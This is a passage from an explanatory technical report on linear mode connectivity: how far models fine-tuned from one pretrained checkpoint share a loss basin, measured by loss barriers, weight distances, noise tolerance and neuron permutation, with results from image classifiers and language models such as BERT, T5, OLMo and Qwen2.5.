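# Why models fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint end up alike, and how far the likeness goes

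## What does it mean to say that fine-tuned models share a basin?

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and a modern language model has billions of them. Most neural networks in wide use have been trained in two stages. In pretraining, developers start from random weights and adjust them on a very large, general dataset. In fine-tuning, they train the network further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as labelled chest X-rays or pairs of questions. A checkpoint is a set of weights saved during training, and the pretrained checkpoint from which fine-tuning starts is called the base model. Developers can fine-tune thousands of different models from one base model.

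Models fine-tuned from one base model usually finish close together in the space of possible weights, and averaging their weights often produces a working model, unlike averaging the weights of two unrelated networks. Researchers often say that such models "share a basin", like several balls resting on the floor of one valley. The phrase also suggests that the models behave alike, which is a separate claim.

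Two fine-tuning runs on the same data can differ because training involves random choices. A number called the fine-tuning seed sets those choices. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared many copies of BERT, a language model from Google, after fine-tuning on sentence classification. Their seed controlled the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small new output layer that turns BERT's internal representation into a label. All other starting weights came from the base model. Some methods keep the descendants even closer to the base by freezing most of its weights and training a small insert. In *Learning from models beyond fine-tuning*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) list these methods separately and use "fine-tuning" only for updating all the weights.

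### Measuring the barrier

A loss is a number that measures how bad a model's outputs are on some dataset; lower is better. Fix the dataset and let the weights vary, and the loss becomes a surface over weight space, with valleys where the model does well. Nobody can draw this surface in a billion dimensions, but anyone with two models can walk in a straight line from one to the other and record the height on the way. Call the two sets of weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. The points on the line are

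$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Each value of $\alpha$ gives a complete network that one can run and score. At $\alpha = 1/2$ it is the plain average of the two models. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this walk exceeds the same mix of the two end losses:

$$B(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_{\alpha}\; L(\theta(\alpha)) - \big[(1-\alpha)L(\theta_A) + \alpha L(\theta_B)\big].$$

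Suppose the two models have losses of 0.30 and 0.34, which average 0.32. If the averaged network has a loss of 0.35, the rise at the midpoint is 0.03, and averaging has done almost no harm. If it has a loss of 0.90, the rise is 0.58, and the averaged network is much worse than either original model. The barrier could be a little higher than the rise at the midpoint, since the peak may be elsewhere, but *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) notes that barriers are typically largest at the midpoint.

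Some authors subtract the plain average of the two end losses from the loss at every $\alpha$; *BUMP* (2026) does so for models whose losses are nearly equal. If the end losses are 0.30 and 0.34, this method gives a barrier of at least 0.02 even when the loss rises in a straight line from one to the other, because the worse end is already 0.02 above the average. The difference is harmless when the end losses are close, but worth checking for when they are not.

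Two models count as linearly connected when the barrier between them is below a threshold that researchers choose. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) measured classification error instead of loss at 30 evenly spaced points between the two models, and treated any rise below 2 percentage points as no barrier. Other researchers set the threshold at the noise in the loss estimate.

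What makes a barrier high? Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, derive an approximation by expanding the loss around both ends, where the slope is zero. When the curvature $H$ (the matrix of second derivatives) is similar at the two ends, the rise at $\alpha$ comes to roughly

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\; d^{\top} H\, d, \qquad d = \theta_B - \theta_A.$$

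So the barrier grows with the distance between the models, and it grows faster if the loss curves steeply along the line between them. Two models can be far apart and still have almost no barrier between them if the loss is flat along that line. The formula is only a guide. Singh and colleagues found its predictions in the right range for real networks, but on their own toy surface, $(\theta-1)^2(\theta+1)^2$, which has two minima with a hump between them, it gives a barrier of 4 when the true barrier is 1.

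Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, remark that people often use "basin" loosely, and offer a strict definition: a convex set of weights (one that contains the whole segment between any two of its members) on which the loss is nearly constant and beyond whose edge the loss rises. Juneja and colleagues replace both conditions on the loss with a single requirement, that the loss of any weighted average of members exceed the same average of their losses by no more than a small tolerance. This report uses "basin" more loosely than either, for a region of weights in which models are linearly connected on a stated dataset. The dataset must be stated because the loss surface depends on it, and two models that are linearly connected on one dataset may have a loss barrier between them on another. Juneja and colleagues also point out that three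 models can be linearly connected in pairs while the loss is still higher in the middle of the triangle between them, which matters when averaging more than two models.

### Why the line has to be straight

Requiring a straight line may seem arbitrary, since a curved path within the basin might also seem to be enough to connect two models.

But winding low-loss paths exist almost everywhere. Two groups showed this independently in 2018, both with image classifiers trained from different random starting weights. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) joined two trained networks by a path with a single bend, and trained the bend. At each step they picked a random point on the path, computed the loss there, and moved the bend to lower it. Loss and test error stayed nearly constant along the resulting path. On the straight segment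 between networks of the same kind, test error rose sharply. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached 90% in the middle of the segment for one architecture, the same as random guessing, and peaked at 80% and 66% for two others.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, used a method from molecular physics to connect two trained networks by a chain of intermediate ones. They adjusted each intermediate network to lower its loss, but moved it only sideways to the chain so that the networks didn't bunch up at the ends. For one deep network on CIFAR-10, the training loss was 0.0008 at the ends and 0.0046 at the highest point of the path, against about 2.3 for an untrained network. The end points were different networks, since the sets of images that two deep networks got wrong overlapped by 70%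 at most. The loss rose more noticeably along the paths between small, shallow networks. For the deep ones, they concluded that the minima are best seen as points on one connected sheet of low loss.

Low-loss curved paths connect independently trained models as well as models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, so such a path can't distinguish the two cases. A straight line can, because loss usually rises sharply along the line between independently trained models. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore restricted their definition to straight lines, to avoid what they call trivial connectivity.

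Even the straight line is an imperfect test of shared origin. Part of the barrier between independently trained networks comes from the arbitrary order in which each network stores its neurons (permutation symmetry, which a later section covers). *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that widening independently trained networks improves the merged model until it matches the originals, with no reordering at all. The lack of a barrier between two very wide networks is therefore weaker evidence of a shared origin than the lack of one between two narrow networks.

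### One region, the same answers, the same dispositions

People may take the claim that two models share a basin to mean any of three things, each of which requires very different evidence.

In the most modest sense, saying that fine-tuned models share a basin means that their weights lie in one region, which is all that a barrier measures.

Models that share a basin can still give different answers, because a loss is an average over a dataset. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of inputs will disagree on 20% of them if they never make a mistake on the same input. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that networks with no barrier between them still differed in their internal representations. They think this is probably because linearly connected networks can perform differently on individual examples.

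On the strongest reading, models that share a basin have the same dispositions, meaning stable tendencies across many inputs, such as a bias, a preference or a way of generalizing. The BERT models studied by Juneja and colleagues show why agreement on a task is not enough to establish this. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The dog scared the cat" implies that the cat was scared by the dog, but not that the dog was scared by the cat. A model that answers yes whenever the two sentences share their words gets the first case right and the second wrong. Ordinary test data contain few cases of the second kind, so this shortcut barely lowers a model's score there. Models that had looked similar differed on a diagnostic set built to defeat the shortcut. In that study, the models that used the shortcut were also separated from the others by a barrier on the ordinary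 data, but the definition doesn't guarantee this. A barrier on a dataset depends only on the models' outputs for inputs in that dataset, while dispositions matter mostly for inputs outside it.

These readings can't be ordered so that each implies the one before it. Models can behave identically and still have a high barrier between them. Take a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both multiply the input by 1, but their average, (5.5, 0.55), multiplies it by about 3. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that such rescaling can make the barrier between two solutions arbitrarily large. A high barrier therefore shows that averaging the models' weights fails, but it doesn't by itself show that the models behave differently.

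### Two senses of "converge"

Saying that fine-tuned models "converge" on a basin can mean that they end up in the same basin, or, more strongly, that training draws them there from different places. The picture of pretraining as a funnel that guides later training to one place is accurate only if they converge in the second sense.

A process converges, in the strict sense, when it reaches the same target from different starting points. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) uses this idea to define an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way. Its simplest example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, the method also used to train neural networks. If someone replaces the program's estimate halfway through with another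 moderate positive number, it still arrives at 1.414. Billiard balls and satellites are not optimizing systems in this sense. Moving one ball a few inches while the others are in motion changes where they all come to rest, and a satellite given a small push has no tendency to return to its old orbit.

In the weaker sense, models share a basin if runs from the same starting point don't drift apart. Two satellites released from nearly the same point at nearly the same speed may likewise stay near each other for a long time, though nothing pulls them together. With a learning rate of zero, all models fine-tuned from one checkpoint would agree perfectly without being attracted to any common solution.

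Even in the weaker sense, networks that start from the same weights don't always share a basin. Frankle and colleagues made two copies of one randomly initialized network and trained them with different data orders. For all but the smallest network they tried, error on the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. A shared start keeps runs together only if it is the right kind of start. Singh and colleagues compare the copies to two hikers descending a mountain in fog. If the hikers lose each other near the summit, they may come down on opposite sides of a ridge, but if they part lower down, they meet again on the valley floor.

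The word "basin" is confusing partly because it has a second technical meaning. In dynamical systems, as the Santa Fe Institute's *When is a basin of attraction like an octopus?* (2021) explains, a basin of attraction is the set of all starting points that lead to the same final state. A basin of linearly connected models is defined by the shape of the loss surface alone, so one can establish that two models share a basin without knowing where training would have taken a third model.

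A funnel is a basin of attraction, a set of starting points from which training leads to one region. Pretraining from scratch does not fit this description in raw weights, because the networks that Garipov and colleagues trained independently had chance-level error between them. If there is a funnel, it must surround the base model, so that fine-tuning from different points near the base model leads to one region. Fine-tuning the unmodified base model with many seeds cannot show this, because every run starts from the same base weights.

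Researchers can test for convergence by making two copies of the base model, adding random noise of a chosen size to one, and fine-tuning both on the same data in the same order. They measure the distance and the barrier between the copies before and after training. If the copies end closer together than they began, or a barrier that was there at the start has disappeared, they have converged. If they began with no barrier between them, moved apart, and still have no barrier, they have only stayed in the same basin.

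Kwok and colleagues ran almost exactly this experiment. They held the data order and all other training noise fixed, so that any divergence came from the push alone. When they trained a small image classifier from random weights, changing a single weight at the start was enough to create a barrier between the two trained copies. The same pushes had much less effect when applied 0.5% of the way through training, and by the halfway point, noise had to reach a tenth of the scale of the initial weights to produce any barrier. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones.

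That is good evidence of robustness, but Flint also requires training to pull copies together, and these results don't show that. In the image-classifier runs, distance and barrier were both negligible just after the push and grew during training, so copies that finished linearly connected had started that way and then moved apart. So far the results fit the satellite better than the square root, though they come from training from scratch, and fine-tuning might pull copies together even if ordinary training does not.

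Longer pretraining doesn't reliably make fine-tuning more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT-type model on five language tasks, starting from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. Longer pretraining also reduced stability in OLMo, an open language model that they fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. These results count against the idea that pretraining carries the weights ever deeper into a funnel, because the most heavily pretrained checkpoint should then have been the most stable.

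## Do models fine-tuned from one checkpoint stay in the same basin?

Image classifiers fine-tuned from one checkpoint usually stay in the same basin. Neyshabur and colleagues first showed this clearly in 2020 with ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network with about 25 million weights. They took a model trained to label the photographs in ImageNet and fine-tuned it on four new datasets, with 50,000 training images each. One was CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays from which the network had to diagnose five conditions. The other three were photographs, clip art and quick doodles from DomainNet, which shows the same 345 kinds of object in several styles. For comparison, they also trained ResNet-50 on the same images from random weights.

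They then took two networks fine-tuned separately on the same dataset and scored the networks along the straight line between their weights. Performance didn't dip anywhere on the line, and some networks in the middle did slightly better than those at either end. There were clear barriers between two networks trained from scratch.

The fine-tuned networks had started from the same weights, though, and the from-scratch networks had not, so any shared start might have been enough to keep the barriers low. Neyshabur and colleagues tested this by training pairs of networks from identical random weights. The barriers became slightly smaller but were still large, so the shared start had to be a pretrained one. This result agrees with what Frankle and colleagues found for copies of one randomly initialized network.

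On the X-rays, networks trained from scratch had barriers between them at both step sizes tried, which suggests that the size of the training steps doesn't explain the result either. It was a possible explanation because fine-tuning worked best with small steps and training from scratch with large ones, and large steps might move two networks farther apart. There was also a small barrier between the best and final checkpoints of a single from-scratch run, but none between the corresponding checkpoints of a fine-tuning run.

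The fine-tuning data didn't have to match either. In one test, they fine-tuned one network on doodles and another on photographs, then tested mixtures of the two networks' weights on clip art, which neither had been fine-tuned on. Performance rose in the middle of the line between the two networks. They saw the same in other combinations, and concluded that networks fine-tuned on any of the three DomainNet sets lie in one basin.

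### Distance, features and mistakes

Neyshabur and colleagues also measured how far apart the networks were in weight space:

| Dataset | Two fine-tuned networks | Two networks trained from scratch | Fine-tuned network and base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 | 237 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 | 157 |
| Doodles | 219 | 777 | 195 |
| Photographs | 193 | 815 | 165 |

On the DomainNet sets, the fine-tuned pairs were about a quarter as far apart as the from-scratch pairs. On the X-rays they were only about a fifth closer, yet only the from-scratch pairs had a clear barrier. Singh and colleagues approximate the barrier as growing with the square of the distance, so a distance of 255 instead of 200 would make it about 1.6 times as high if the curvature were the same. That increase can't explain why one kind of pair had a barrier and the other had none, so the loss must also be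 flatter along the line between the fine-tuned networks.

The last column allows a rough check on whether the runs moved in related directions. Unrelated directions in a space this large are almost exactly perpendicular, so two runs that each moved 157 from the base model in unrelated directions would end about 222 apart. The clip-art networks ended 178 apart. The same calculation gives 336 for the X-ray networks, which ended 200 apart. If both runs in each pair moved about equally far, they moved partly in the same direction.

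Fine-tuning seems to spread copies to a typical distance, however small their initial difference, without creating a barrier between them. Kwok and colleagues repeated their push experiment on a ResNet-50 that they had pretrained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The copies ended about 39 apart after a push of 0.001% of the scale of the initial weights, and about 40 apart after a push a thousand times larger. The barrier was zero to two decimal places in both cases.

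Neyshabur and colleagues used centered kernel alignment to compare, layer by layer, how the networks represent images internally. The score is near 1 when two networks arrange the same images in the same pattern and near 0 when the patterns are unrelated. On the X-rays, two fine-tuned networks scored 0.82 in the first block of layers but only 0.16 in the last. Two from-scratch networks never scored above 0.05. On clip art, the fine-tuned pairs scored between 0.12 and 0.43, again with the lowest value in the last block. Their weights also differed more in the later layers. The low scores near the output are consistent with the differences Kwok and colleagues found between other linearly connected networks.

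Sharing a base model made networks' mistakes more alike on X-rays, but only slightly on clip art. On clip art, two fine-tuned networks disagreed about which images they got right in 1,203 cases, against 1,631 for two networks trained from scratch. But the from-scratch networks were also less accurate (58%, against 74%) and had more mistakes in common (5,359, against 3,165). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.79 for the fine-tuned pair and 0.77 for the from-scratch pair when calculated from these counts, even though the from-scratch pair had a high barrier between them and the fine-tuned pair had none. The X-rays allow a fairer comparison because accuracy was within three percentage points for every condition. There, fine-tuned pairs disagreed 16% to 32% less often than from-scratch pairs.

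Pretraining helped even when the new images had little in common with photographs. Neyshabur and colleagues cut images into square blocks and shuffled them, using smaller and smaller blocks down to single pixels. This destroys shapes and edges but keeps the overall mix of pixel values. On photographs and clip art, pretraining improved final accuracy less as the blocks got smaller, as one would expect if the network had been reusing visual features. But pretrained networks learned much faster than randomly initialized ones on the shuffled images, so the base model's weights must supply something besides features. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute this additional benefit to low-level statistics of the data.

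### The basin in numbers

Neyshabur and colleagues made their strict definition of a basin measurable with two numbers, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. Take a convex set $S$ of weights, and let $\mu$ be the average loss over the set. The first condition is that the loss hardly varies inside:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim U_S}\,\big|\ell(w) - \mu\big| \le \epsilon,$$

where $w$ is a random member of $S$. The other conditions concern the edge. Draw a line from one random member through another until it reaches the edge of $S$, and then step off, either in a random direction or further along the line, by a random distance of typical size $\delta$. In both cases the average loss must be at least $2\epsilon$ above $\mu$. Without these conditions, any small patch in the middle of a flat region would count as a basin of its own.

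The loss here is the error rate on test images. For a pair of networks fine-tuned on photographs, $\epsilon$ was 0.0038 and $\delta$ was 49.14. The average error in the set was 21.1%, and individual networks typically differed from that average by less than 0.4 percentage points. Moving a distance of about 49 beyond the edge of the set raised the error by at least 0.76 points. For doodles, $\epsilon$ was 0.0034 and $\delta$ was 49.14, and for clip art they were 0.0054 and 98.28. Two networks trained from scratch did not share a basin at any reasonable value of $\epsilon$.

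These numbers cover only part of the definition. Neyshabur and colleagues looked for the edge of the basin by extending the line through two fine-tuned networks in both directions, so they explored only one line in a space of 25 million dimensions. On that line, the fine-tuned networks lay near the edge of the basin rather than its centre, which may be why the networks between them did slightly better.

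### Shaking a language model

Large language models have hundreds of times more weights than ResNet-50, and researchers have mostly studied their loss surfaces in another way. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) took a single trained model and added random noise to its weights. For each weight, they drew a number from a bell curve, multiplied it by a small factor $\alpha$, and added the result to the weight. They then ran the model on a set of benchmarks and repeated the tests with larger values of $\alpha$. The noise moves a model with $n$ weights a distance of about $\alpha\sqrt{n}$, so tiny changes to each weight add up to a long move. For a model with 7 billion weights, $\alpha = 0.003$ gives a distance of about 251.

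The benchmarks covered general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and refusal of harmful requests (AdvBench). On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the mathematics score stayed at 0.84 and the general-knowledge score at 0.76 until $\alpha$ passed 0.0015. The programming score began at 0.88 and fell to 0.80 at $\alpha = 0.003$, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. Different random directions gave almost the same curves.

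Chen and colleagues say pretraining creates a "basic capability basin", the region in which a model keeps its general abilities. Later training in programming, mathematics or safety then forms "specific capability basins". They measure all of these basins outward from the same finished model, so the narrower ones lie inside the wider ones. This sense of "basin" differs from the one used so far because it describes a model's tolerance to noise around one point, without comparing it to a second model.

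The width of these regions differs between model families. In Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the safety region was about as wide as the basic one, and the programming region was narrower. In a Mistral model of similar size, the safety region was much narrower than the basic one. Chen and colleagues infer that further fine-tuning is more likely to damage programming ability in Qwen and Llama, and safety in Mistral. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model, with half a billion weights, had no flat region, while the 32-billion-weight model's region was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's.

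The claim that pretraining creates the basic region is less well supported than the measurements. Chen and colleagues tested only chat and instruction-tuned versions of these models, because base models could not hold the conversations that their benchmarks required. They saw a region widen during pretraining, but in a model with 127 million weights that they trained themselves. They did not compare the large models before and after the later training stages, which would have shown whether those stages form new regions or reshape an old one.

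The flat floor also depends on how the model is scored. Each benchmark answer counts as right or wrong, so a model whose weights have been disturbed can become less confident, or word its solution differently, without losing any score. When Chen and colleagues instead measured likelihood (the probability the model gives to the correct text), the surface was a smooth curve with no flat floor. Barriers are normally measured with a likelihood-based loss, so the line between two models could cross a barrier while benchmark scores stayed the same.

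### From random noise to a straight line

If a model tolerated every disturbance up to some distance, there would be no barrier between its siblings within that distance, because the straight line between any two of them would also stay within it. But Chen and colleagues tested random disturbances, and a random direction in a space with billions of dimensions almost never lines up with the few directions in which the loss is steep.

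A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model has a billion weights, and its loss surface has a curvature of 1 in a thousand directions and is flat in all the others. A random move of length $r$ raises the loss by about

$$\frac{r^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{tr} H}{n},$$

which is $r^2/2$ times the average curvature over all $n$ directions (the trace, $\operatorname{tr} H$, adds up the curvatures). For $r = 10$ this is 0.00005, too little to notice. Now take two fine-tuned models that are also 10 apart, but in the steep directions, each at the bottom of its own valley with this same curvature. The approximation from the previous section puts the rise at the midpoint at $100/8 = 12.5$, which would ruin any language model. The noise test would find no difference between this pair and a pair separated only in flat directions.

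Chen and colleagues searched for steep directions and found one along which every ability collapsed at the smallest step they tried. Fine-tuning directions fell between this worst case and random noise, depending on the data. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version behaved much like random noise. The basin was narrower along the direction of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Along the direction of a few steps of training on harmful requests, safety collapsed quickly while the other abilities survived.

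A barrier between two models lightly fine-tuned from the same checkpoint looks unlikely, because light fine-tuning moves a model so little. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca moved it by only 3.14, against a noise radius of about 251. If two runs each move 3.14 from their common start, the whole line between them stays within 3.14 of that start. The long-context version was 152 away, also inside the radius. A reasoning model that DeepSeek made from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 359 from its starting point, which is outside the radius, although Chen and colleagues write that all common fine-tunings lie inside. The radius is approximate, since they give its noise scale as 0.003 in some places and as 0.01 or 0.03 in others.

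They also prove a bound that covers every direction, including the worst. It relies on the fact that an average over many noisy copies of the model can't change faster than a fixed rate as the weights move. But the bound holds only out to a distance of about 0.01, and even the lightest fine-tuning they list moved the weights by 0.071, so it covers none of the runs they compare.

Tolerance of noise is still somewhat informative about fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues pretrained two copies of the 127-million-weight model, one normally and one with random noise added to the weights at every step, which widened its noise-tolerant region. After both were fine-tuned on Alpaca, the loss on the original pretraining text had risen by 0.55 in the ordinary model and by 0.40 in the one pretrained with noise. The wider region went with less forgetting, but this experiment concerns the path from a base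 model to one descendant, so it doesn't show whether there is a barrier between two descendants.

### Barriers measured in language models

In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned pairs of copies of T5, a Google model that takes in text and writes text. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the other was a reading-comprehension test. The copies in a pair differed in their data order, or in random noise added to the pretrained weights before fine-tuning. In both cases, performance stayed level at 24 points along the straight line between the two copies' weights, after 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 steps of fine-tuning. It also stayed level when the two copies learned from separate halves of the same dataset, so this result doesn't depend on memorizing the same examples.

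The result changed when Qin and colleagues froze T5's weights and trained only adapters, small modules inserted between its layers, which amounted to 2.38% of the weights. When the two copies' adapters started from different values, performance dropped sharply partway between the two copies. Adapters are new modules with no pretrained values, so the trained parts of the two copies had no shared pretrained start. Full fine-tuning doesn't always prevent barriers either. Juneja and colleagues found them between BERT classifiers, and a later section discusses why.

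Very few direct measurements of the barrier between two fine-tuning seeds seem to exist for the large language models in use today. Most recent work measures related quantities instead.

*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) reports the loss along the line between a base model's weights and those of its descendant. Most of the model families tested had no barrier between the base and its instruction-tuned version, whether the whole network was mixed or one block of layers at a time. Llama-3.2-1B was an exception. Mixing its last block alone gave a barrier of about 2.76 nats, meaning the probability of the correct next token fell on average by a factor of about 16, though its interior blocks showed no barrier. For the programming and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had undergone long further pretraining, the loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats along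 the line. This fits the distances Chen and colleagues reported, in which the 7-billion-weight mathematics version lay 1,821 from the ordinary instruction-tuned model, about seven times the noise radius.

Loss can stay low on the straight lines from a base model to each of two descendants, yet rise on the line between the descendants. Suppose a model has two non-negative weights, $x$ and $y$, and a loss of $xy$. Put the base at (0, 0) and the descendants at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The loss is zero all the way from the base to either descendant, because only one weight changes, but it is 0.25 halfway between the descendants, where both weights differ from the base. Tests that only compare base models with their descendants can't detect this rise.

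Developers often assume that large models fine-tuned from one checkpoint are linearly connected, without measurements to confirm it. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026), for example, uses linear connectivity to explain why one can mix an "Instruct" model with a "Thinking" version trained to reason at length. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) measures barriers in large models, but between independently trained checkpoints, after correcting for symmetries in their weights. It examines whether models without a shared starting point can be brought into one basin.

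*Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) compared fine-tuning runs with different seeds for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Each seed selected different training images, as few as one per class, so the runs differed in their data as well as in their random choices. The lines between the finished models still showed no sign of a barrier. On satellite photographs, the best mixture of two models had a test loss about 0.07 lower than the better of the two, and on pictures of pets the gain was smaller. This extends the pattern that Neyshabur and colleagues found to a newer kind of model, but an image-and-caption model provides only weak evidence about chatbots.

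The closest test on a text-generating model is the push experiment that Kwok and colleagues ran on a version of OLMo with about a billion weights. They fine-tuned each pair of copies for 5,000 steps and scored 11 points on the line between them. Barriers appeared, and they were higher when the push was larger or came earlier in fine-tuning. However, the copies differed only by that one push, in the direction of an extra training step, whereas runs with different seeds differ at every step. Kwok and colleagues argue that a single push therefore gives a lower limit on the divergence from ordinary training noise, and they confirmed this on a small image classifier, using pushes the size of one training step. If this also holds for OLMo, two runs with different seeds would have a barrier between them at least as high as the one from a push of that size.

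## Why does fine-tuning keep models so close together?

The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning barely changes the weights. The line between two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint is therefore short, which leaves little room for the loss to rise along it.

### How high a barrier can be over a given distance

The loss can only rise above the mix of the two end losses if it curves downwards somewhere on the line, as the ground does at the top of a hill. Suppose two models are a distance $d$ apart, and the curvature of the loss along the line between them is never below $-\kappa$, so that $\kappa$ is a limit on how sharply the loss curves downwards. Let $g(\alpha)$ be the height of the loss above the mix of the two end losses. Then $g$ is zero at both ends, and

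$$g''(\alpha) \ge -\kappa d^2.$$

The factor $d^2$ appears because $\alpha$ only runs from 0 to 1 while the weights move a distance $d$. Now subtract a parabola that curves downwards at exactly this limiting rate:

$$h(\alpha) = g(\alpha) - \frac{\kappa d^2}{2}\,\alpha(1-\alpha), \qquad h''(\alpha) \ge 0.$$

The new curve $h$ is also zero at both ends, and it never curves downwards, so it can't rise above zero in between. Therefore

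$$g(\alpha) \le \frac{\kappa d^2}{2}\,\alpha(1-\alpha) \le \frac{\kappa d^2}{8},$$

because $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is never more than 1/4. The barrier is at most $\kappa d^2/8$.

For the loss $xy$ from the previous section, the barrier equals this limit. The descendants at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are $\sqrt{2}$ apart and the downward curvature between them is 1, so both are 0.25. The approximation by Singh and colleagues has a similar form, but it uses the curvature at the two ends, where the loss curves upwards, and it can be too high or too low. On their toy surface it gave 4, while the limit is 2 and the true barrier is 1.

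Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks on clip art that were 178 apart after fine-tuning and 822 apart after training from scratch. If $\kappa$ is the same for both pairs, the limit is about 21 times looser for the from-scratch pair, so distance could explain a lot there. It explains much less on the chest X-rays, where the fine-tuned pair had no barrier although it was only about a fifth closer than the from-scratch pair.

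Neyshabur and colleagues also measured how far each X-ray network moved from its starting weights, using a different scale from their other distances. The fine-tuned network moved about 19% farther than the one trained from scratch, so it hadn't stayed unusually close to its starting point.

Kwok and colleagues found that image classifiers trained from scratch reliably had higher loss barriers between them when they were farther apart, but they found little or no correlation between distance and barrier height among fine-tuned language models. Something other than distance must therefore determine the curvature of the loss between fine-tuned models.

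### Neurons that keep their places

Averaging two networks combines the first neuron of a layer in one network with the first neuron of that layer in the other, whatever those neurons compute. A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how badly this can go. Let $\text{relu}(z)$ be $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise, and take

$$f(x) = \text{relu}(x) - \text{relu}(-x).$$

This network outputs $x$ for every input $x$. One neuron responds to positive inputs and the other to negative ones. The weights into the two neurons are (1, −1), and the weights out of them are also (1, −1). Swapping the neurons changes both pairs to (−1, 1), and the network still outputs $x$. But averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks makes all four weights zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. A network a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the original to the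 swapped one outputs $(1-2\alpha)^2x$, which is only $x/4$ at $\alpha = 1/4$.

The neurons in a layer can be reordered, along with their connections, without changing the network's output. This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer of 100 neurons has about $10^{158}$ possible orders, so two networks trained from different random weights are unlikely to end up with the same one, even if they learn the same features. Two networks fine-tuned from one base model start with their neurons in the same order. As long as fine-tuning only adjusts what each neuron does, averaging the two networks' weights combines neurons with similar roles.

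Researchers can test how much the order of neurons matters by changing it. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) introduced three algorithms that reorder one network's neurons to match a reference network. One of them, weight matching, looks for the order that brings the two sets of weights closest together. Each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing connections, so the reordered network computes exactly what it did before. By reordering neurons, they removed the loss barrier between two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, which they believe nobody had done before. They argue that loss surfaces often contain nearly a single basin if neurons can be reordered, but they also give a counterexample, so this can't be true of every network.

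Aligning more than two networks is harder. Git Re-Basin's method for several models repeatedly reorders the neurons of one model to match the average of the rest. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average needn't lie in any basin, since averaging unaligned networks usually produces a network that performs poorly. It instead merges models in pairs, so eight become four, then two, then one. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), maps all the networks to a common order without using any of them as the reference.

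Copies of one randomly initialized network start with the same neuron order, as models fine-tuned from one base do, but they usually end up with a barrier between them. A shared order may still be all that fine-tuned models get from their base, if the neurons of a random network have no settled roles and early training assigns the same roles in a different order in each copy. In that case, reordering the neurons of one copy should remove the barrier.

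Kwok and colleagues tried weight matching on ResNet-20 copies whose starting weights differed only by a small perturbation. It didn't lower the barriers at all. The algorithm may have missed a better ordering of the neurons, but they think this unlikely, because the same kind of matching does lower barriers between networks with different random starts. More probably, the copies had learned different features. If so, a shared neuron order is not enough to keep fine-tuned models close, and pretraining must also fix much of what the neurons compute.

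Fine-tuning changes what neurons compute, sometimes a great deal. On the X-rays, Neyshabur and colleagues compared the internal representations of the base model and a fine-tuned network, again using centered kernel alignment. The similarity score fell from 0.62 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last block. Yet in every part of the network they compared, two fine-tuned networks were more like each other than like the base (0.82 against 0.46 in the first block, for instance), so fine-tuning had changed the features partly in the same way in both. The results on clip art were mixed, and in the last block the fine-tuned network was much closer to the base than to the other fine-tuned network.

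### How much training two models need to share

If pretraining keeps models close by settling their features before the runs separate, then copies split after some point in ordinary training should also end up with no barrier between them. Frankle and colleagues looked for that point. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and trained each copy to the end with a different data order and different random alterations of the images. Then they measured how much the error rose on the line between the finished copies. They repeated this with earlier and later splits, averaging each result over nine combinations of starting weights and data order.

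| Network | Images | When the copies could separate without a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | From the start |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | After 1.5% of training |
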